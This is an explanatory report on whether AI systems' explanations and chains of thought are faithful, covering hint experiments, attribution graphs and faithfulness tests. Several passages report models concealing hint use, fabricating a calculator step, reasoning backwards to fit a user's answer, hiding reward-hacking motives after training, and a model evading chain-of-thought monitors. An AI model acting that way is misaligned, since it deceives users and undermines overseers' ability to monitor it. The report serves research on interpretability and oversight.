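If the model writes "408" straight away and someone then asks how it got there, its justification can't have produced the answer, because the answer came first. The justification may still be correct, but the answer would have been the same if it weren't. A chain of thought can also have no effect on the answer, if the answer was already fixed before the model started writing.

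### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples that favoured a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the correct option every time. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers followed the bias, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the examples. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as evidence against the simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning alone leads to the answer. If two prompts produce much the same reasoning but different answers, something other than the written reasoning must have made the difference.

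Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. If the answer is the same without the last three sentences, it probably didn't depend on them.

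| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting it short |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The last column is the area above a curve that shows how often the model kept its original answer as it was given more of its reasoning. The area is 0 if cutting the reasoning short never changes the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra, compared with less than 10% on the easy science questions. Oddly, on the logic questions, the reasoning often changed the model's answers but hardly made them more accurate.

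In another test, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the original model's reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The model was still using the altered text, since 6% is 20% of 30%.

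Two more tests checked for computation that the text might hide. The first replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether a longer text helps just by giving the model more processing before it answers. The dots never improved accuracy and slightly reduced it on some tasks. In the second, another model paraphrased the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same, though paraphrasing should have lowered it if the wording contained a code that people can't see.

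Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the written reasoning mattered less as the model got larger and the sums got easier, as would be expected if the model could add the numbers without writing out the steps.

These tests measure whether a model depends on the reasoning it writes, which isn't quite the same as whether that reasoning is faithful. A model could carry out the steps internally and also write them down accurately, in which case cutting the text wouldn't change its answer. Lanham and colleagues had no separate way to observe the model's internal process, and say that without one they can't know whether the reasoning was faithful.

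Later work has tried to make models' answers depend more on their stated reasoning, or to find which steps the answers depend on. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) had models split a question into smaller ones, and found that mistakes inserted into this reasoning changed the final answer much more often than mistakes in an ordinary chain of thought. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupted steps at different positions and examined the model's internal states to find where in the chain a step has the most influence. It used only cases where the model answered correctly, so its results may not hold for the reasoning behind wrong answers, which is often what people most want explained.

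### Planted hints

Researchers returned to Turpin's approach to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic and others published tests that add a hint, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", to a multiple-choice question. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* explains that researchers check whether models switch to the hinted option more often than to the others, and then whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Models often used the hint without mentioning it.

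A model may change its answer the second time it is asked, even without a hint. Suppose that after a hint pointing to (A) is added, 30 answers out of 100 switch to (A) and 4 switch to each of the other options. About 4 of the 30 switches to (A) were probably chance, so the hint caused about 26. If 13 of those 26 answers mention the hint, the model disclosed it half the time.

This calculation needs a model that uses hints, because one that ignores them has nothing to disclose. In its documentation for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that the model used hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the test less informative.

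A 2026 replication, *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires complex reasoning*, measured how often models followed a simple hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often they chose the same option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. The models with small differences weren't necessarily more open about hints, since they may have followed fewer of them.

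*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers have read too much into such results. An explanation can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because no step-by-step narrative could include everything that happens inside a model. Jacovi and Goldberg made a similar point about explanations in general. By contrast, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) raises concerns about how people use chains of thought. It estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built them into a model or dataset, 244 also treated them as a way to make the model interpretable, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

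It seems fine for an explanation to leave some things out, but a chain of thought that omits the one thing that changed the answer will mislead anyone who uses it to predict what the model would do without that thing. For example, a doctor might read a model's four reasons for a diagnosis without knowing that the model switched to it because the referral letter suggested it. She would think she had a second opinion when the model had only repeated the one in the letter.

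The omitted hint may also affect the answer by shaping the written reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information nudges the model's choices as it writes, such as which consideration to raise next, while each step still looks reasonable. Such a model could pass all of Lanham and colleagues' tests, because damaging the text would change its answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

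A researcher who can trace the computation doesn't have to guess from the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model works along two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" plus "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
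2. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The model wrote 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

That is how schools teach addition, and it does give 95. The model does look up 6 + 9, but the graph also shows a rough estimate that the explanation leaves out, and it shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues found much the same graph when they asked the question in the wording they had used to get the explanation, so the model probably hadn't switched methods. They think the explanation doesn't match the method because the model learns to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learns to explain by imitating the many explanations in its training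 data. It learns to add through whatever changes to its weights make its answers more accurate, and those changes don't have to match anybody's explanation.

The graph is also incomplete, so it can't rule out some carrying that the method missed. But other models also seem to use unusual methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add by what they call the "Clock" algorithm. On a clock face with ten positions, moving forward 9 places from 6 ends at 5. Few people would describe their own addition this way, so a model that learned to explain itself from people's writing probably wouldn't either.

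Lindsey and colleagues also traced some chains of thought. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it claimed. It had no such method for the cosine of 23,423. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

In another case, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would fit. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) Weakening the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning led to the new answer.

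A test that only edits the text would probably have given a misleading result here. If someone had changed 0.8 to 0.6, the model might well have written 3. That would show that the answer came from the cosine, but not that the cosine came from the user's answer.

These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their method doesn't explain attention, so they can't say why the model attended to the user's answer.

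### Tasks that need written reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) suggests treating a language model's chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that takes many steps, and checking whether it contains enough information to monitor the model, without expecting it to record every influence. Similarly, a student doing long division in an exam has to write down most of her working, but she can copy her neighbour's answer without writing anything. Her paper is therefore a more reliable record of how she did a long calculation than of whether she cheated on a simple question.

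The hint experiments can test this with clues that are hard to use. A simple clue gives away the answer, but a harder one might give the number of the correct option as the remainder when a long product is divided by 5, so the model has to calculate before it can use the clue. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* says that when a model used a clue that required a chain of thought, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

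The 2026 replication found something similar across several companies' models, extending earlier work by Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini. With complex hints, the rate of undisclosed hint-taking fell almost to the rate with no hint. This alone doesn't prove that models disclose complex hints, since they might fail to use them. METR's finding is more informative because it concerns cases in which the model used the clue.

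*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* applies the same idea to safety. It argues that a hidden influence could nudge a model into some harmful choices, but that complicated scheming would take reasoning the model has to write down. The argument seems good as long as the model needs the written reasoning. Whether it does depends on the model as well as the task. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models needed it less.

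A model's architecture can also change how much it has to write. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) describes the reaction to OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. A looped transformer passes its activations through some of the same layers several times, which lets it do more work before writing each word. The experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning where people couldn't read it. This worried them more than any difficulty in monitoring Astra's own reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

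### What happens when training rewards the text

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative if the reward depends on what the chain of thought says. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 1 point if its reasoning mentions a forbidden hint. If it uses the hint to answer correctly, it scores 0 if it mentions the hint and 1 if it doesn't. If it ignores the hint and answers incorrectly, it scores 0. The model is therefore rewarded for hiding its use of the hint, even though the developer wanted it to stop using the hint.

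Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained in a similar way. It had learned to seek high scores from reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed quirks, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate. After further training penalised it for mentioning these quirks, it concealed the reasons for its behaviour when people asked about them.

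Its activations were more informative. A feature related to the quirks was active on all 100 short messages when the researchers formatted them as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format. One of the supposed quirks was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers weakened the related features, the chance that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. However, the researchers knew what to look for because the model's trainers had given it the goal.

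With commercial models, outsiders usually have to rely on what the developer reports. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a person or another AI system can detect a model's behaviour, in this case by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the longer technical document calls the overall decrease "substantial".

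OpenAI also says that its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It says it found no sign of hidden codes in the text, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. A model can behave better on average while its text becomes a poorer guide to the occasions when it doesn't. OpenAI's overview doesn't include a cause for the decrease, so it could come from pressure on the text, the architecture, greater ability, or some mixture of these.

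Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says the Astra results show the importance of auditing methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

### Training a model to report on itself

If models wrongly explain how they add numbers because they learned from people's explanations, developers could instead train them on correct descriptions of their own behaviour. Developers would first have to get those descriptions from a source other than the model.

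Suppose a model chooses between flats. Researchers vary the rent and the commute across thousands of choices, and find that the model will accept up to ten more minutes of travel to save \$100 a month. They ask it what trade-off it makes and reward answers close to ten minutes. Then they test it by asking about a trade-off that wasn't in the training, such as price against battery life in laptops, where they have measured its choices but never told it the result.

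Even a correct answer about laptops wouldn't show that the model had drawn on its internal state. The answer could reflect what most people prefer and happen to be right. Researchers can check this by giving several copies of the model different, unusual preferences and seeing whether each copy reports its own. They can also have a separate model predict the first model's trade-off from examples of its choices. If the predictions are as accurate as the first model's report, the report may still be useful, but an observer could have worked out everything in it.

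Researchers can also change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. Gurnee and colleagues did this when they swapped soccer for rugby, as described earlier, and Claude's answer changed accordingly. That is good evidence that the answer depended on the state it was supposed to describe. But naming a sport is much easier than describing a method, so Claude could pass this test and still wrongly say that it adds numbers by carrying the 1.

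Training a model to explain itself can only be as good as the measurements it uses. If developers reward a model for matching SHAP scores, it will learn to predict those scores, including misleading ones. Like other explanations, a self-report can go out of date if the model keeps training.

### Systems designed to explain themselves

Engineers were trying to build machines that explain themselves before today's language models existed, usually by adding a separate part that monitors the system and explains it. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed this research in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*. They found 507 papers, judged 105 relevant, and counted only 24 as describing a self-explaining system, which they define as one that can generate and output explanations of its behaviour while it runs.

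They excluded methods based only on LIME or SHAP, on the grounds that a ranking of inputs isn't an explanation until someone works out what it means. They then placed the 24 on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, an explanation is available if someone looks for it. At level 2, the system recognises that something it did needs explaining and explains it without being asked. Level 3 adds explanations for different audiences, and level 4 adds follow-up questions. A level 5 system could explain everything it has done, will do or would do.

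By the review's classification, no system built so far goes beyond level 2. Five systems reach that level, eight are at level 1, and the other eleven exist only as concepts, some with partial prototypes. One of the working systems, by Kridalukmana and colleagues, runs in a driving simulator. It has a model of how the car's awareness of its surroundings leads to its actions, and presents an explanation whenever an event calls for one. Only one or two of the concepts reach level 4. The review's text puts a framework called MAB-EX at that level, but its table lists MAB-EX at level 3 and a different design at level 4.

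The search covered papers up to April 2025 and used terms such as "self-explainable", so it would have missed most of the work on chains of thought. Only one system on the list relies on a language model. It prompts the model to classify a web address as phishing or not and to justify the verdict in no more than 40 words. Beyer and colleagues put this system at level 1.

Neither their definition nor their levels require the explanation to be true. The phishing detector could give a reason as unfaithful as Claude's account of addition and still be at level 1, and a system that gave such reasons without being asked could reach level 2. Some of the papers measure how accurate or faithful their explanations are, but Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating them. Authors chose whatever measure seemed to suit their system. None of those who built or proposed self-explaining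 systems tested whether the explanations were robust, for example whether they stay the same when the input changes slightly.

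## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

No single test of faithfulness is generally accepted, but researchers use several kinds that don't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. Most change the input, the network or its training data, and compare the result with what we would expect if the explanation were faithful.

### Deleting the highlighted words

The simplest tests delete part of the input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for explanations that highlight words in a text. If $m(x)$ is the probability a classifier gives its chosen answer for text $x$, and $r$ is the highlighted words, then

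$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the words the explanation highlights, the probability is 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. With only those words, it is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words changes the probability a lot, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the words alone give nearly the same probability as the full review.

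Some methods score every word instead of highlighting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also test random scores, since deleting half a review may lower the probability whichever half it is. These are their results for film reviews:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
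| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

The last column shows how well the top-scoring words match the words people marked as evidence. Attention has the best match but the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, so the most plausible explanation here isn't the most faithful by that measure. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

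*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) scores an explanation only by whether deleting the words it highlights changes the classifier's prediction. A fall in the score for "positive" from 0.90 to 0.51 would not count if the classifier still chose "positive". The paper also deletes the same number of words for every method, because otherwise explanations that highlight phrases would lead to more deletions than those that highlight single words.

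Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree. Suppose the review is "Slow but charming. I've seen it twice", and the classifier again gives 0.90.

| Highlighted word | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twice | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| charming | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

"Twice" wins on comprehensiveness and "charming" wins on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that either score can also disagree with a third measure, infidelity:

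$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a random change to the input and $s$ is the model's output. Infidelity is low if the attributions correctly predict how much the output changes.

The tester has to choose which changes to try, and that choice can determine which method scores better. In the earlier kinetic-energy example, the removal method scored the two inputs 30 and 30, while integrated gradients scored them 10 and 20. If the tester sets one input at a time to zero, the output falls by 30 each time, so the removal method has an infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 250. If the tester sets both to zero at once, the output still falls by 30, but the removal method now has an infidelity of 900 and integrated gradients has 0.

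Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is correct for every purpose, because highlighting a word could mean that the output depends on the word or that the word is enough to produce the output. Which meaning to test depends on how the explanation will be used.

American lenders must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance says these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The law leaves open which group the applicant should be compared with to identify those reasons. The guidance gives two examples, people who scored at or just above the pass mark and all applicants. If the first group averages one late payment and the second averages three, an applicant with two looks worse than average in the first comparison and better than average in the second.

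### Retraining after deletion

A more basic problem with deletion tests is that a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The network may therefore fail because the picture is strange rather than because important information is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that classified ordinary photographs with 76.7% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the useful information.

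Their test, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
4. Repeat this for other percentages and for a random ranking.

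A better method should make accuracy fall more. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network) all did worse than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine estimates from noisy copies of the image, did far better than random.

However, the retrained network isn't the one people wanted to explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the original network recognised cows by the grass around them. A faithful method would rank the grass highest, and ROAR would remove it. The new network could then learn to recognise cows by their shape, so accuracy would hardly fall and the faithful method would get a poor score.

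The holes can also reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A reasonable method removes pixels from the side with the object, so the new network can learn to tell the side from the position of the hole. On a standard set of small photographs, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the pattern of removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

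Their alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with a blend of the neighbouring pixels and a little noise, which makes the hole hard to spot. ROAD doesn't retrain the network and takes about 1% of the computing time. It also made the results more consistent. With the average colour as filler, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (correlation −0.01). With ROAD's filler and no retraining, the correlation was 0.58.

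ROAD still shares a bias with ROAR. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished heat maps before testing them. Blurring can't add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD.

The likely reason is the shape of what gets deleted. In photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%, because scattered holes hide less of the bird. Some of the improvements from blurring were small, but a map can clearly score better without revealing more about the network. The shape of the deletions may account for part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

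### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heat maps by changing the network instead of the input. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that shows what it learned should change a lot.

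In a second version, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a heat map for a CT scan looked the same after the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it couldn't be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

Plain gradients passed both versions. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost immediately.

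*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes two main criticisms. The first is that noise gets an excellent score, because a method that drew random dots would produce a different map every time and so look highly sensitive to the weights. Gradient maps are often noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

The second is that randomising layers shouldn't always change a faithful map much. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whatever their weights are, so the lake should stay dark on the map as long as the early layers are intact. Some networks also have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising that layer may leave the outputs similar, in which case the explanation should stay similar too.

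The result of a randomisation test also depends on how similarity is measured. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two smooth maps without negative values, so a map can appear to fail the test even when it has changed substantially. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after the researchers randomised all the weights, but only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the image was the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test but deliberately leaves out SSIM, the measure that Binder and colleagues criticised most.

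Sarpong and Commey say that a method must pass these tests to count as an explanation, but that passing isn't enough. Even the requirement to pass needs some care, because how much a map should change depends on how much the network's behaviour changed. But a map that stays the same when every weight is randomised is still useless for finding out what the network learned.

### Planting the answer

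Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by building a model whose mechanism they already know and checking whether the explanation method finds it. The tests of TCAV on captioned photographs and of sparse autoencoders on artificial data took roughly this approach.

Researchers can also use planted answers to check the tests themselves. Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a simple linear model. They then supplied the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs at the top. Deleting inputs in this order without retraining the model quickly reduced accuracy, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

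*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to name a shape, and another learned to name a digit in the same images. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those for a random network. So guided backpropagation passed a version of the test it had failed before, which suggests that the earlier result depended partly on the task.

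Even if researchers plant the answer in the data, they can't be certain that the network learned to use it rather than some other cue. They can remove this doubt by writing the weights by hand, as in the earlier two-unit network whose output was $3z_1$. But hand-written networks are small and tidy, so a method that works on them may fail on a large trained one.

### Predicting what the system will do

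*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave on related inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing this:

1. Show an observer a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question. The observer predicts the model's answer to the changed version.
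2. Show the observer the same things plus the explanation, and ask for another prediction.
3. Run the model on the changed question and see which prediction was right.

If observers guess correctly 70 times out of 100 without the explanation and 82 times with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 12 percentage points. Measuring their accuracy without the explanation is essential because many answers are easy to guess. The observer can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both.

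The results so far are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that language models' explanations of themselves help. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied mistakes and unusual behaviour, found that explanations from two Qwen models, one of them very large, helped none of five observer models. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker observers but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the answer. The result of a test can therefore depend on which observer reads the explanation.

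An explanation can also improve an observer's predictions of a model without showing her how the model works. If a model explains an answer about rivers by listing facts about rivers, she may predict its next answer better because she has learned some geography and the model usually gets geography right. One way to check is to give other observers the same facts from an encyclopedia. If they predict the model's answers just as well, the first observer learned nothing about the model from its explanation.

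Developers can turn this test into a training method. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that lets another model predict its answers. This could make the reasoning more informative, but a high score on the same test would then be weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the model was trained to achieve it.

### Changing the named cause

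If an explanation names a cause, a tester can change that cause and see whether the behavior changes. Suppose a simulated car brakes, and the explanation is that a pedestrian was on the crossing. The tester can remove the pedestrian, leave everything else alone, and rerun the same moment. In a separate run, she should make a change of similar size that the explanation implies is irrelevant, such as removing a parked bicycle. If the car doesn't brake in either run, the pedestrian may have had nothing to do with it. If it still brakes without the pedestrian, the explanation could be wrong, or the car could have had another sufficient reason to brake, such as a red light.

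*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) calls an explanation tool "inherently faithful" if running the model can show directly whether the tool's central claim is true. "Without the pedestrian, the car would have kept going" can be tested this way, but a heat map can't, because no single run can show whether a pixel's score is right. The distinction is useful, but the name overstates it a little. The claim about the pedestrian could be true even if the car brakes for any tall moving object, and the tester would discover that only if she thought to try another such object.

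Activation patching applies the same idea inside a network. The look-ahead experiments on Leela are fairly convincing, partly because they included comparisons such as cutting other connections in the same attention head.

### When the tests disagree

| Test | Suits | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Highlights and attributions | Deleting or keeping these parts has the expected effect on this output |
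| Deletion with retraining | Comparing attribution methods | A new network couldn't easily replace what was deleted |
| Randomisation | Heat maps | The map depends on the weights or the training labels |
| Planted answer | Any method for which someone can build a suitable model | The method finds this mechanism in this model |
| Prediction | Explanations in words, surrogates, short programs | The explanation helps this observer with these inputs |
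| Intervention | Counterfactuals, circuits, any explanation that names a cause | Changing the cause has the stated effect in the cases tried |

Some combinations are pointless. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so its explanations of itself would pass the randomisation test automatically.

Different tests can give very different results for the same method. Guided backpropagation fails the original randomisation test, passes the version with planted objects, and does worse than chance on ROAR. Yet Binder and colleagues found that it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a deletion test without retraining. These results can all be correct, because a method that mostly outlines objects may pick out pixels that the network needs while revealing little about what the network learned to do with them.

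Of the results from 2025 and 2026, the negative ones seem the most secure. Song and colleagues' blurring experiment relies only on the assumption that blurring a map can't add information about the network, which they prove. The finding that Qwen's explanations didn't help five observers applies only to those models and tasks, but it came from directly comparing the observers with and without the explanations.

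Rankings of attribution methods are much less reliable. A ranking based on ROAR or ROAD should at least include a blurred copy of each map. Using more than one test also helps, as *qZACH-ViT* does. Two of the methods it examined scored well on deletion, but by some measures their maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, so the researchers treat those scores with caution.

### Why a pass isn't proof

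All these tests cover a limited number of changes, and two different mechanisms can respond identically to every change tested. VIPER's tree matched the original network's score at toy Pong but had a weakness that the network didn't share. More tests would rule out more wrong explanations but wouldn't prove that the remaining one is right. For some attribution methods, the impossibility theorem shows that the scores alone can't guarantee better predictions than guessing about how the model responds to small changes.

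Hooker and colleagues point out that nobody would need to estimate which inputs matter to a model if they already knew. Researchers usually get around this by planting the answer themselves, but they can only plant mechanisms that somebody could think of and build. This seriously limits the test for systems that find their own solutions. A method tested only on ordinary digital circuits could recover every planted mechanism and still fail on Thompson's circuit, because whatever stored the length of the pulse wasn't in the logic diagram.

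Prediction and intervention tests are still possible in such cases, since they need only a system that runs. Thompson used interventions to find the unconnected cells that mattered, before he could explain what they did. But these tests can only check an explanation that somebody has already proposed. If a dozen explanations of how AlphaZero chooses a move all fail, researchers won't know how close any of them came, because they have no correct explanation to compare them with.

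## Explaining a system that keeps changing

Tests of faithfulness normally assume that the system stays the same between the explanation and the test, but a self-evolving agent may change. Suppose an online shop's support agent refuses a refund in March, the customer complains in June, and the agent has rewritten its instructions a dozen times in between. If the shop then asks the agent why it refused, the answer comes from a version that didn't make the decision. Resubmitting the request doesn't help much either, because the current version might approve it.

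The shop has to explain the March version, so it needs to know exactly what that version was. Apart from its model, an agent is mostly text, and ordinary software can produce a diff, a list of every line that differs between two versions.

| Part | What a comparison shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Sentences added, removed or reworded | Whether the model follows them |
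| Memory | Entries added or deleted | Which entries the agent used in a given case |
| Tools and other code | Changed lines | Whether those lines ran in a given case |
| Model weights | Up to billions of slightly different numbers | What the differences mean |

A diff also doesn't show what effect a change had. The June instructions may contain a new sentence about late parcels, but that sentence isn't necessarily why the agent now approves the refund. The shop can check by deleting the sentence and running the June version again. If the agent still approves the refund, something else made the difference.

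To explain the March refusal properly, the shop would need to have kept several things:

- the instructions, memory and code as they were that day, and access to the same model, which its provider may since have retired
- everything the agent received, including the memory entries it retrieved and the results its tools returned
- what the model wrote at each step, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently
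- each later edit, with the reason for it and any test results.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its working versions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started it with one simple coding agent, which could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeated these steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
2. Have a separate language model read the record of a task the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
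3. Have the parent make that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, then on more if it passes.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Only about half of the children could still edit code. The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

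where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n_i$ is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$. One that solves 30% and has none gets about $0.12 \times 1 = 0.12$, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent.

In 80 iterations, the best score on a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The run took about two weeks and used the same model throughout, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. The winning agent's ancestors include two versions that scored below their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues always picked the best agent as the parent, the search reached only 39.7%. The winner therefore exists partly because a random draw sometimes picked weaker versions as parents.

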